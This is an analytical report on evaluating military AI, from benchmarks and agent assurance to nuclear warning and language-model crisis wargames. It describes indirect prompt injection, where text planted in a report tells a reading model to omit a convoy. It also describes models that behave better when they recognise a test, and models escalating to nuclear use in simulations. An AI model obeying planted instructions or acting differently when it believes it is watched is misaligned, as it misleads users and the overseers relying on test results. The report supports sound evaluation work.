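The cheapest way to test a language model is to ask it questions with known answers. A computer can mark thousands of multiple-choice answers in minutes, and every model can be given the same questions. But guessing inflates the score. If a model answers a share *k* of the questions correctly without guessing and guesses the rest from four options, it scores *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 on average, so a score of 70% suggests that *k* is only 60%. Published questions can also leak into training data. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST, the US standards agency, plans to grade models on exclusive data, which should reduce leakage while the data stay private. Even without leakage or guessing, a high score on questions about river-crossing doctrine doesn't show that a model can plan a river crossing.

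Experts can grade a whole plan, and it helps if they can check it against a fixed set of facts. In one of the US Air Force's DASH experiments on battle planning, people and AI tools received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included the commander's intent and each weapon's chance of defeating a given target, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Expert grading is slow. Two officers who each spend 20 minutes on each of 500 plans need 333 hours between them, and they may not agree. If each accepts 80% of the plans and they give the same verdict on 72%, their agreement is only slightly above the 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, expected if each accepted 80% at random. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. In this example, kappa is (72 − 68) / (100 − 68), or about 0.13, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

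A second language model can grade the plans instead, using written criteria. This is fast, but the grader makes errors. If it passes 95% of good plans and 40% of bad ones, a planner whose plans are good 60% of the time will score 73%. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on such graders. Some came close to human reliability on software tasks, but in the first expert-annotated benchmark of models that grade agents' work, none did well on every type of task. Verdicts changed when researchers reworded the criteria without changing their meaning. Rewriting an agent's stated reasoning but not its actions raised false-positive rates by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues reasonably conclude that model graders suit exploration and sorting better than certification. Testers can have experts regrade a random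 sample to estimate the grader's errors.

Language models can give different answers to the same question, even at settings that users expect to prevent this, so testers also repeat each task. Suppose two models both average 80% on 100 tasks. Model A succeeds on the same 80 tasks in every run, while model B has an independent 80% chance of success on each task in each run. Over five runs, model A would get 80 tasks right every time, while model B would get only about 33 right every time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A unit could learn which 20 tasks model A fails and avoid using it for them, but model B's failures would have no pattern to learn. Repetition measures consistency only on the tasks tested, so even a thousand runs of one supply problem show little about how a model will handle a different one.

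In hostile prompting, testers look for inputs that make the model reveal secrets, break rules or give false answers. An enemy who never uses the model could still attack it by planting a sentence in a public report that tells any model reading it to leave a certain convoy out of its summary. This attack, called indirect prompt injection, works because a language model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text. A filter that checks the format of incoming documents will let the sentence through. A red team's success rate is only a minimum estimate of the model's vulnerability to hostile prompting.

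### Military benchmarks

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026), one of several published sets of military tasks, tests 21 commercial language models with 519 prompts on the law of war, rules of engagement and the US military's ethics rules. It scores both accuracy and refusals, which is sensible because a model that refused every question about targeting would break no rules but would be useless. Johns and colleagues report "critical gaps" in the models' safety for military use. The prompts fall into 12 categories, averaging about 43 each, so a score of 80% in one category would have a 95% margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The benchmark can therefore find broad weaknesses but cannot rank models of similar quality within a category.

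*WARBENCH* (2026) tests nine models on 136 tactical scenarios from wars since 1945. The open-source models reasoned much worse when the terrain was complex or one side was much stronger than the other. *WARBENCH* also warns that a model that does well on cloud computers with perfect information may fail on small field computers in combat. Using real wars keeps the scenarios realistic, but the outcomes of many of those battles are probably in the models' training data. Testers could check whether a model is relying on those outcomes by changing the place names and one decisive fact, such as which bridge is down, and seeing whether the answer changes as it should.

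*SALUTE* (2026) covers eight doctrine and news tasks with multiple-choice and open-ended questions. One question is why artillery units can put off surveying their positions while GPS is working, and the answer is that GPS makes the survey less urgent. A model adapted for defence beat two versions of Qwen3-8B, a small general-purpose model, on all eight tasks. This is evidence that specialised training helps a small model, but it doesn't show that the adapted model would beat the much larger models on GenAI.mil. *MA-Bench* (2026) measures operational planning, which is closer to staff work.

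None of these benchmarks is enough on its own to justify fielding a planning tool, because they test only the model. A headquarters would connect the model to its own databases, and its own staff would read the output.

### The Pentagon's request for an evaluation tool

In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for a reusable way to test whole AI systems. The programme, MYSTIC DEPOT, has two parts, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* (2026). One is a method for building benchmarks around government tasks, including choosing the inputs and scoring rules, setting a baseline and providing "gaming resistance". The other is an evaluation harness, software that gives any vendor's system the same tasks, records what it does and scores the results. The harness must work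 on unclassified and classified networks, including computers with no outside connection, and support automated hostile prompting.

In the solicitation that Peck (2026) describes in *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*, the Pentagon wants to know whether human-machine teams "achieve better mission outcomes than either humans or AI alone". Suppose staff alone produce a workable plan 70% of the time, the AI alone 85% and the two together 80%. A test that compared the team only with unaided staff would show a ten-point gain. Comparing the team with the AI alone as well would show that the staff were making the AI's results worse, perhaps by rejecting good plans.

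Singh (2025) gives a reason to test the arrangement of people and machines as well as the model. In experiments on finding roadside bombs, changing only how the human fitted into the system significantly changed the results, while technical performance stayed constant. Enlarging the map while keeping the density of bombs the same also significantly changed the results for some arrangements.

The harness must also repeatably simulate overload and failing networks. A tester could cut an agent's connection for ten minutes in the middle of a task, move several units in the simulated battle, and restore the link. The tester would then record whether the agent detected that its information was old, whether it warned the operator, and whether it repeated an order it had already sent. Running the same interruption on every vendor's product would make the comparison fair.

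The request covers much of what the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommended, including mission-specific tests and metrics for human-AI teams. But it leaves the hardest part to bidders, who must propose how to determine what counts as a good score. Vendors could also tune their products to the tasks in a shared harness, so those tasks would have to change often.

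### Why long tasks are harder to test

If an agent succeeds at each step 99% of the time and the steps are independent, its chance of completing a 50-step task without error is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. To reach 90%, it would need to succeed at about 99.8% of steps.

The calculation is a useful warning about long tasks, but real errors are not independent, and the true figure can be higher or lower. Errors may cluster in hard tasks. Suppose the agent gets 99.9% of steps right on nine tasks out of ten, and 91% on the tenth because it misreads the map. It still averages 99% per step but completes about 86% of tasks without error. An agent may also detect and correct its mistakes. If it corrects 80% of them, only 0.2% of steps leave an error behind, and about 90% of tasks succeed.

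The figure falls if small early flaws make later steps harder. An agent that misreads a date may look up the wrong weather, choose the wrong road and then calculate the fuel correctly for that road. If its success rate drops from 99% to 97% per step in the second half of the task, it completes only about 36% of tasks without error. Testers have to run whole tasks because testing each step on clean inputs would not reveal the drop.

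Testers have to examine an agent's trajectory, which is the full sequence of steps, tool calls and messages, as well as its final answer. An agent could produce a sound supply plan after reading a file it had no authority to open, or after sending a test message to a real unit.

### What established tests assume

Richard and colleagues ask how much confidence such tests can justify in agents for command and control. They collected 240 test practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen specialists. They frame the problem with an assurance case, which consists of a claim about what must be true for a system to be acceptable, the evidence testers observed, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. For the drone, the claim might be that it finds 90% of vehicles on dry grassland. The evidence is 29 successful flights, and the argument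 is that the fielded drone has the same model and will fly over similar grass.

They say that test results for agents can be accurate and still reveal little about the fielded system, because the argument linking the two is weak. They identify eight assumptions behind established methods and explain how agents weaken each one.

| What established tests assume | Why an agent may not fit |
|---|---|
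| Testers can sort behaviour into classes and sample each class | It combines tools into actions nobody listed |
| Testers know what inputs the system will receive | It chooses which sources to consult |
| The connected systems stay the same | New databases, tools and agents join after the test |
| Repeated trials are independent and come from a stable process | Each step affects the next, and memory carries over between runs |
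| Results stay valid until somebody declares a change | Memory can change its behaviour without a new software version |
| The objective stays fixed | It reorders its priorities as events unfold |
| Parts behave in combination much as they did alone | Agents pass each other free text that no specification defines |
| An operator can supervise the system | It may act too fast, or in ways too opaque, for the operator to follow |

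The assumption that test results stay valid until the software changes is perhaps the least obvious. In one scenario, an agent maintains a picture of ships at sea from one watch to the next. It passes on its own guesses along with real sightings, without marking which is which. After a month, those guesses influence how it interprets new reports. Nobody has changed the software, so no rule requires a new test, yet the agent no longer behaves as it did when it was tested. Wiping its memory every night would restore the tested version, but the agent would lose the picture it is meant to maintain.

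### A command scenario

In another of their scenarios, an agent tracks the readiness of every unit in a theatre and proposes new assignments without waiting for a request. One proposal would move a maintenance unit between support areas. Another would move the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins, leaving the attackers exposed. A tester who sorts cases by type would put both under "reassign a unit" and might check only the harmless one. Random sampling would not solve this. If five of 1,000 proposals were this dangerous, a sample of 50 would miss all five about 77% of the time.

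Richard and colleagues doubt that testers can support a broad claim such as "the agent allocates forces well". They think narrower claims are possible if the methods mature. The following details are hypothetical, but they show what such claims might be for this agent:

- The agent has a limited job. It may propose moves only for units on a fixed list, in one theatre, using named databases.
- Testers can recognise a bad process. They check the recorded steps to see whether the agent looked up each unit's current task before proposing to move it. A harmless proposal made without that check counts as a failure.
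- A separate program enforces critical rules. It blocks any proposal to move a screening unit within 12 hours of an attack, unless the commander has authorised it.
- Testers know how much the agent varies. They run the same morning 50 times from the same starting memory and record how far the proposals differ.

The separate program is the most valuable of these because, like the X-62A's safety trips, it stays the same when developers change the model. But if a commander assigns the screening task by radio and nobody enters it in the database, the program will let the dangerous move through. It also covers only dangers that somebody thought to write down, and a rule such as "do not spoil the commander's plan" is too vague for a program to enforce.

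Richard and colleagues set out ten narrower claims. Some concern change over time, such as the claim that testers can distinguish a real shift in behaviour from normal variation, find its cause, and correct the mistake everywhere the agent stored it. Others concern groups of agents. A supply agent, a strike agent and an intelligence agent may each produce a valid part of a plan but assume different dates for the attack, so someone has to test the combined plan.

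They make no claims about supervision, because the evidence would have to come from experiments with people, which they did not review. This is a large gap, since the promise that commanders stay in charge of Agent Network depends on supervision. Based on their scenario, testers could measure supervision by increasing the number of proposals per hour and recording when officers stop rejecting bad ones.

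### Does the reasoning hold?

Richard and colleagues inferred the problems from the properties of agents and from descriptions of test methods, without testing an agent themselves. They acknowledge that classified programmes may already have solutions. Many of the remedies they discuss come from early research, and nobody has tried them in a military command.

If an agent's memory affects what it does, and that memory has changed since last month, then last month's test was of a different agent. No experiment is needed to show this, but one is needed to measure how large the difference is. An agent that has a fixed list of tools and forgets everything after each task meets most of the eight assumptions fairly well, and an army could choose to buy one.

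Some experiments they cite suggest that the effects can be large. In one, an attacker who combined two apparently safe models got unsafe outputs 43% of the time, although each model complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. This result supports testing models in combination, but the attacker chose the combination, so it does not show how often cooperating military agents would fail. They also cite a finding that, for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than the normal variation between runs. This casts doubt on claims that a design makes agents better as well as on claims that it makes them worse.

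Human staffs arguably break the same assumptions. Officers choose their own sources, remember earlier operations and change priorities, yet armies still certify headquarters through exercises. The comparison is fair up to a point, and it supports testing agents in long exercises as well as on question sets. However, armies have decades of experience of how staff officers fail, which they lack for agents. A hundred headquarters could also easily use the same model and make the same mistake on the same day, which is much less likely when each has a different human staff.

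The size of the memory effect, at least, is easy to measure. Testers could give the same 200 problems several times to a fresh agent and to a copy that had been through a two-week exercise. If the two agents' results differed no more than the fresh agent's results varied between runs, the old test results would probably still apply for that length of use. Until armed forces publish such measurements, the eight assumptions are best treated as a checklist for each system.

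### Models that recognise a test

An exercise can also mislead testers if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently than it would in real use. A language model's training text includes descriptions of AI tests, and a test often contains clues such as tidy files, invented names or an unusually easy opportunity to break a rule. Training that rewards good behaviour on test-like tasks could produce this difference even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone.

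In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute replayed a cybersecurity scenario in which a model had attacked a real software project. Newer models attacked less often, but their output also stated more often that the scenario was a test. These models may be safer, better at detecting tests, or both, and the attack rate alone is not enough to determine which.

If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its score can greatly understate how often it will break rules in real use. Suppose a model never breaks a rule when it detects a test but breaks it in 5% of all other cases. If it detects 90% of tests, testers will measure a violation rate of 0.5%, a tenth of the real rate. Running more trials would reduce the random error in that estimate but not correct the bias.

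Models can easily recognise military exercises as tests, because exercises commonly use fictional countries and mark messages with the word "exercise". Testers can remove those marks on an isolated network, build tasks from records of real operations, and compare versions with and without obvious clues. If a model behaves better when the clues are present, the results with clues are less trustworthy. Reading the model's written reasoning also helps, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. A model that has seen thousands of exercises might also mistake a real emergency for another exercise.

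### Monitoring after fielding

Real use avoids some of these problems, and Richard and colleagues argue that part of the evidence has to come from it. One method they describe is to keep a frozen copy of the agent that testers approved and regularly run it on a sample of the fielded agent's tasks. Suppose the frozen copy's answers differ between two runs on 12% of problems, but differ from the fielded agent's answers on 25%. With a few hundred problems, that gap would be strong evidence that the fielded agent has changed. Someone would still have to find out whether it had learned something useful or gone wrong.

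Monitoring can also detect new inputs, broken connections and operators who have stopped rejecting any of the system's outputs. It lets officials specify when old evidence is no longer valid, such as after a new tool, a new model or three months of accumulated memory, and name the person who must then order a new test. This matters on a portal like GenAI.mil, where vendors may replace models often.

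Alarms should measure performance against a fixed baseline. If a monitor compares each week only with the one before and reacts only to a drop of at least two percentage points, an agent that loses one point a week can fall 20 points in 20 weeks without triggering it. The frozen copy guards against this, but it does not provide ground truth, because after a battle nobody may know whether a rejected plan would have worked better than the one the commander chose.

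Monitoring also starts too late to prevent the first failure. That is tolerable for a travel form or a draft supply schedule that a clerk will check, but much less so for an agent that influences which targets a commander sees, because staff may find the mistake in the log only after the strike. A long record of good service also does not transfer easily to new conditions. A year of reliable work on peacetime supply reports would be weak evidence of how an agent would perform in the first week of a war, when the network is failing, the enemy is planting false reports and the staff have no time to check.

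## Nuclear warning and crisis decisions

A missile-warning system's first serious mistake could start a nuclear war, so an army cannot learn from its mistakes in use as it could during a supply agent's first month. Testers also cannot calculate the system's recall on real nuclear missile attacks, the events they most want it to detect, because no country has ever launched one.

Testers can still measure a good deal if they take each function separately. These are some possible metrics:

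| Function | What testers can measure | What has no ground truth |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor warning | Share of real rocket launches detected, time to the first report, error in the predicted impact point, false alarms a year | Detection of a large attack; whether a launch is hostile |
| Communications | Share of test messages that arrive intact and on time, time to recover from a cut link | Performance during a nuclear attack |
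| Planning | Arithmetic errors, broken constraints, time to produce a plan | Whether the plan would work and how the enemy would respond |
| Advice to leaders | False statements, omissions from summaries, changes in the advice when someone repeats the question | Whether the advice was right |

Sensor warning has the most data because countries regularly launch satellites and test missiles, and each launch is a chance to check the sensors. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Hruby and Miller, 2021), a paper for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, points out that newer missiles have fewer recorded launches, so developers may have to add data simulated from the physics of rocket combustion. Data on failures of warning systems are even scarcer. Even a perfect record on single rockets would not show how well the software performs when 300 rockets are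 launched at once.

### How often an alarm would be real

Suppose a warning system examines 10,000 ambiguous events a year, such as satellite launches, fires and glints of sunlight, and one attack happens per century. If the system wrongly flags one harmless event in 10,000, it raises about 100 false alarms in the century. Even if it detects the attack, only about one alarm in 101, or 1%, is real.

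The false-alarm rate would have to be one in a million for half the alarms to be real. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below that would take about three million representative trials without a false alarm. That is about 300 years of events, during which the system would have to stay unchanged, and the trials would not measure recall.

Requiring two sensors to agree can reduce false alarms, but proving by counting trials that their errors are independent is as hard as proving that false alarms are very rare. Suppose a satellite and a radar each have a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same event once in a million. Testers could check each sensor's rate with about 3,000 trials without a false alarm, which would take less than four months. But if something the sensors share, such as the computer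 that combines their data, makes both appear to report an attack once in 100,000 events, the combined rate is about 11 in a million, and 3,000 trials would have only a 3% chance of revealing the shared fault. Requiring agreement also lowers recall. If each sensor independently detects 99% of attacks, both will detect the same attack only 98% of the time.

The figure of one attack per century is a guess, and the chance of an attack changes from day to day. If it rises to one in 1,000 on a particular day of a crisis, an alarm from the original system on that day is about 27% likely to be real. Sensor tests cannot measure the chance of an attack before an alarm, because estimating it requires political judgment. A program that shows leaders a "probability of attack" therefore relies on somebody's estimate of that chance, and testers should ask whose estimate it is and how the program updates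 it.

### Three false alarms

The best-known false alarms of the Cold War had quite different causes.

| Date | Cause | How people caught it | Would component tests have found it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979, United States | A training tape, loaded into a live warning computer, simulated a large Soviet attack | Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, and these showed no missiles | No, because the parts worked; testers had to check that exercise data could not reach live displays |
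| June 1980, United States | A failed computer chip put false missile counts into warning messages | The counts changed without any pattern, and the sensors showed nothing | Probably not when the chip was new; feeding corrupted messages into the system could have exposed the weakness |
| September 1983, Soviet Union | Satellites mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for five missile launches | The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that a first strike would use so few missiles, and radar did not confirm them | A laboratory test of the sensor might well have passed; trials at many sun angles and with many kinds of cloud had a better chance |

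All three cases support testing the whole chain, from sensor to decision, and inserting false data at different points. They also show the value of information from outside the part that failed. Petrov, for example, drew on a belief about how wars start, which did not come from the satellite data.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) argues that an AI system combining all the warning data in 1979 would almost certainly have mistaken the training tape for a real attack. A realistic tape contains everything the sensors would report in a real attack, so somebody has to look beyond the sensor data to recognise it as false. This is right if the tape replaces all the AI's inputs. However, the officers in 1979 caught the error by checking the sensors directly, and software with its own direct connection to them might have detected the same contradiction. Testers could settle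 this for a particular design by feeding a simulated attack into each point of the chain in turn and recording which parts of the system, if any, detect the conflict.

Historical cases like these are useful for finding faults but poor for estimating how often faults occur, because there are few of them and every developer knows about them. A team that adjusts its model until it rejects the 1983 false alarm, in which sunlight reflected off clouds was mistaken for missile launches, can no longer use that case as an independent test.

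### Validating a model on a few real cases

Researchers who look for signs of secret nuclear programmes have the same shortage of examples. *Testing and Evaluation of Data Analytic Approaches for Nonproliferation* (Anderson, Stewart and colleagues, 2023) describes work at the Los Alamos, Pacific Northwest and Oak Ridge national laboratories in the US. When the events of interest are rare, a random test sample may contain very few of them, and those few may not represent the rest. Reusing the same small sample also inflates the score through leakage.

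Anderson and colleagues suggest holding one metric fixed while comparing models on the others. In their example, three methods of estimating uncertainty had almost the same calibration error, about 0.13, and similar accuracy, 67% to 69%, when sorting nuclear research abstracts by subject. But the share of cases in which the right subject was among those the model considered credible ranged from 70% to 83%. The method with the highest share took 217 minutes to run, while the others took less than three. A warning centre could similarly fix the number of false alarms at what its crews can handle and compare the models' recall, with a strict limit on running time.

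Another of their examples shows how little a small test can establish. Researchers at Oak Ridge added noise to signals and compared an ordinary classifier with one designed to tolerate noise. At one noise level the noise-tolerant one was right 41% of the time and the ordinary one 25%, but at a slightly lower level the noise-tolerant one did a little worse than the ordinary one. All the reported percentages are rounded multiples of 1/32, which suggests a test set of only 32 signals. If so, the 41% result reflects just five more signals classified correctly than the 25% result.

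Checking a model's reasons can add evidence when there are too few cases for reliable statistics, but it can also mislead. The Oak Ridge team made pictures from signals and expected a good model to concentrate on the vertical stripes in them. A general-purpose vision model sometimes did, but it had classified the pictures as curtains.

None of this work concerned missile warning, and it does not remove the 300-year limit. It does suggest that testers could set a more modest aim. They could show that the system handles every known type of harmless event, measure how it behaves when the data are unlike anything in training, and state plainly that the estimate of its recall in a real attack comes from simulation.

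### Weapons, crews and command links

Communications are easier to test, because officers can send as many practice messages as they like. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) describes how US Strategic Command, which directs American nuclear forces, has its communications tested. The analysis is based on a June 2020 testing instruction that the Nautilus Institute, a research group Hayes directs, obtained through a freedom of information request.

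The command asks the armed services to report the reliability of the weapons separately from that of the chain of command. Weapon system reliability is the probability that a warhead detonates at its intended point, ignoring enemy action. The services first estimate it from a series of operational tests, then run enough tests each year to detect a decline of a specified size. The required number of tests is secret, but a small number would make a decline hard to detect. With four test flights a year, for instance, a missile whose reliability had fallen from 95% to 80% would still have a 41% chance of no failures that year.

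The metric for the chain of command is the probability that crews receive a valid launch message and complete every necessary action within the time limit. Where feasible, a flight test starts with a practice message so that one trial covers the whole sequence. Twice a year, missile crews also simulate a launch, turning the keys without firing a missile. The Giant Ball exercise checks the radio link between airborne command posts and missile silos. Strategic Command grades a connection rate of 99% as green and anything below 96% as red.

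Planners then calculate the chance that a weapon arrives at its target:

probability of arrival = survival before launch × weapon reliability × penetration of defences × (1 − chance of hitting terrain on the way)

The planner's formula does not include the chain of command. Hayes gives a hypothetical example in which a missile is 90% reliable and its crew has an 85% chance of receiving and carrying out the order. The true chance of a working launch would be 0.90 × 0.85, or 76.5%, but the formula would use 90%. No stated rule links the grades for radio links to the crew figure. Each service chooses its own way of averaging, subject to approval. If crews succeeded 98% of the time for nine years and 80% in the tenth, with equal numbers of tests each year, the cumulative average would be 96%, while the latest year's figure would be 80%.

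Keeping the figures separate shows which part needs repair. But a president who hears only the weapon figure could easily overestimate what an order would achieve. Hayes argues that this false confidence could make nuclear use more likely. That is possible, but the instruction alone is not evidence of how presidents think.

Both figures have a more basic gap, because they measure whether weapons work when a leader orders their use but not whether they stay unused when no valid order exists. A crew that launched on any message would score perfectly on the command figure. Testers would also have to send faulty and forged messages and count how many the crews rejected.

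Peacetime tests also have limits for nuclear communications. General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress in 2019 that he had not once lost contact with the nuclear force in 27 months, but that he could not really explain why the system worked so well. By the rule of three, 27 months without a loss is consistent with a true rate as high as one loss every nine months, and that estimate assumes unchanged conditions, which a nuclear war would not provide. Ashton Carter, later US defence secretary, argued in 1987 that connections would come and go as explosions disturbed the atmosphere, aircraft moved and batteries ran out, so a single probability of connection would mean very little. A curve showing the share of links working after one minute, ten minutes and an hour, under several assumed attacks, would be less misleading, though most of its points would come from simulation.

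The 2020 instruction has no metrics for AI. Hayes proposes adding detection error rates, resistance to hostile inputs, the time people and software take to work together, and separate command figures for normal operation and operation under cyberattack.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have mostly used wargames to test how language models would advise leaders. They describe a crisis to a model, ask it to act as a leader or adviser, and record how far it escalates. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues put several models in charge of invented nations. Most of the models escalated, some began arms races, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern. Those models are now obsolete, but the design influenced later work.

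In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action could differ from the announced intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the scores Payne used to rank them. The program occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one to simulate an accident. The table gives the share of its games in which each model reached each level.

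| Model | Nuclear signals, such as alerts | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of a strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played six games against each rival and both sides of one game against itself, for a total of 14 appearances, so the gap between 86% and 64% is three games (12 versus nine). In the last column, both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from the accident rule, after it had chosen a slightly less extreme action. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

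No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, even when losing. After one side used nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time, according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. However, only some scenarios had deadlines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story.

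An escalation metric can easily change meaning in press reports. In the paper, 95% is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* describes it as the share in which models threatened nuclear strikes, and Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* (2026) describes it as the share in which they decided to deploy nuclear weapons. Payne also wrote in a blog post that tactical nuclear weapons were used in almost all games. This can be consistent with the lower figures in the table, because a game counts if either side used them. A useful report of such a test has to state which action counts, whether one side or both must take it, and whether accidents are included.

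The largest of these tests uses single questions instead of a game. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested eight American and Chinese models on 151 scenarios, 76 of which concerned escalation. They expanded the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the country the model advised and adding sentences about the danger. They gave each model every prompt five times, shuffling the options, and collected about 380,000 responses. An earlier benchmark of foreign-policy questions from CSIS, where several of the researchers work, found that models differ widely and that their advice depends on the country they advise.

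In the escalation scenarios, each model chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. The share of answers that chose either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats, and every model chose actual nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers. Gemini was the most likely to avoid escalation altogether, at 58%, but also the most likely to use nuclear weapons, at 1.9%, so an average level of escalation would have misrepresented its behavior.

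The models were also inconsistent. When a model was given the same escalation prompt five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An adviser who asked only once could not tell that a second try might reverse the answer. Gemini was the most consistent model but also chose nuclear use most often, so consistency alone does not show that a model is safe.

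Changing which country the models advised had a larger effect than adding alarming sentences. On average, they chose nuclear options in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. The difference could be bias or a reasonable reflection of different military doctrines. Jensen and colleagues rightly say that they cannot tell which from their design, because the questions have no correct answers. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when asked to reason in Japanese instead of English.

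### Whether these games predict anything

Payne considers such simulations a powerful tool for strategic analysis, provided that researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning. He calls the models' rate of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but any use in a game would look high by that measure because no leader has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. It is better to compare the models with people playing the same game, who also know that nobody will die. Lamparth and colleagues did this in 2024 with a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues included a human group.

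The models may have behaved this way because they do not understand stakes as people do, as Zhao, a researcher quoted by Common Dreams, suggested. Another possible explanation is that they understood the game and played to win. Every one of Payne's contests ended with a winner, most of them by knockout, so a player trying to win had little reason to make concessions. Researchers could test which explanation is right by rerunning the crises with a scoring rule under which both sides lose heavily if anyone uses a nuclear weapon.

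The multiple-choice format also distorts results. When Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of escalation prompts with "None of the above" added, the models chose it in 12 of 64 responses. In those responses, they mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Models' tendencies in one area also did not carry over to others. Claude was among the least forceful models in escalation but refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. If a model's answers to one nuclear question do not predict its answers to another, it would be rash to use them to predict the model's effect on a real crisis.

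The games are more convincing as tests for faults than as predictions. If a model gives opposite advice when someone repeats a question word for word, it is unreliable as an adviser, whether or not the scenario resembles a real war. Nobody can turn a rate of 8% or 23% into a probability of nuclear war, because no government is known to let a language model decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

A more relevant test would use the system a headquarters plans to install, with its documents, tools and instructions, and measure how it affects the people using it. Testers could give 40 teams of officers the same crisis and let half the teams use the system. They would then compare how far the two groups escalated, which options they discussed and which false statements they accepted. The result would still come from a game, but it would measure human decisions, which are the ones that matter.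 Jensen and colleagues recommend research on human baselines and human-machine interaction.

### What to test and what to keep out

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Lin shows that this may guarantee little. If an automated chain processes all the sensor data and gives the president a single confident recommendation, the president still makes the decision but has only the information the machine supplied.

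Lin therefore looks at each use separately. He considers a use less risky if mistakes have minor consequences, companies already do something similar, people have time to review the output, there is a clear ground truth, the rest of the system can work without the AI, and something independent can limit the damage. These conditions don't add up to a score, but the more of them a use meets, the stronger the case for it. Predicting when a part will wear out meets most of them, but almost none apply to judging an enemy's intentions in a crisis.

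Hruby and Miller oppose any use of AI in automated retaliation and favour a ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapons until the technology is better understood and proven. They are more favourable to AI in communications and decision support, which they consider relatively low-risk and likely to reduce the chance of war. They want developers to try AI in less dangerous military systems first, test it rigorously against corrupted data and deception, and keep checking it after deployment.

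The Federation of American Scientists has published similar advice from individual authors. In *On the Precipice*, Hays (2026), a former Pentagon adviser, assigns the highest level of risk to launches without human authorisation, attack assessments from opaque models that shorten the time for human decisions, and crisis advice that leaders treat as authoritative under time pressure. He rates software that decides which information commanders see first as medium risk, and maintenance and training simulators as low risk. He wants independent audits, including attacks by red teams. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, a memo by a policy fellow, adds that tests should measure how often a model makes things up, using data relevant to its intended use, and should include operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure.

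Hruby and Miller disagree with Lin and Hays mainly over decision support, partly because the term is broad. It covers both a program that calculates fallout from the weather forecast and one that recommends a strike, but testers can check only the first program's answers. Hruby and Miller also wrote in 2021, before the experiments with language models. For any software that recommends what a leader should do, the inconsistency that Jensen and colleagues found supports the more cautious view of Lin and Hays.

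Sorting AI uses by risk can miss the connections between them. Hays's low-risk group includes simulators that imitate an enemy for training, yet the 1979 false alarm came from training data that reached a live computer. Even a low-risk simulator therefore needs a test in which engineers try every route by which its simulated missiles could appear on a real warning screen.

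## Deciding to buy or field on the evidence

After the testers report, an acquisition official decides whether to buy the system, weighing the results against its price, the schedule and the needs of units waiting for it. Testers mostly advise, although on major US programmes the law lets them delay certain steps.

### What a tester can block

Under *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, a major programme may not begin operational testing until the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves the test plan in writing, including its funding. The director also decides how many copies of the system the government must buy for the tests. Officials may not make a final decision to go beyond low-rate initial production until Congress has received the director's report on the results. Congress must get the same text as the Secretary of Defense, which guards against omissions like that of the F/A-18's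 range limits.

The director cannot stop a purchase, so the department can buy a system even if the report is unfavourable. The department can also put a system into operational use before the report exists, but the director must then deliver the report as soon as practicable.

The limit on production protects buyers of aircraft better than buyers of AI. Under another provision of *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, one purpose of low-rate production is to supply articles for operational tests, so the government can test a few aircraft before paying for hundreds. Copying an AI model costs almost nothing, and the risky step is usually when military units start to rely on it. The law allows them to do so before operational testing.

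### Waivers, limits and stages

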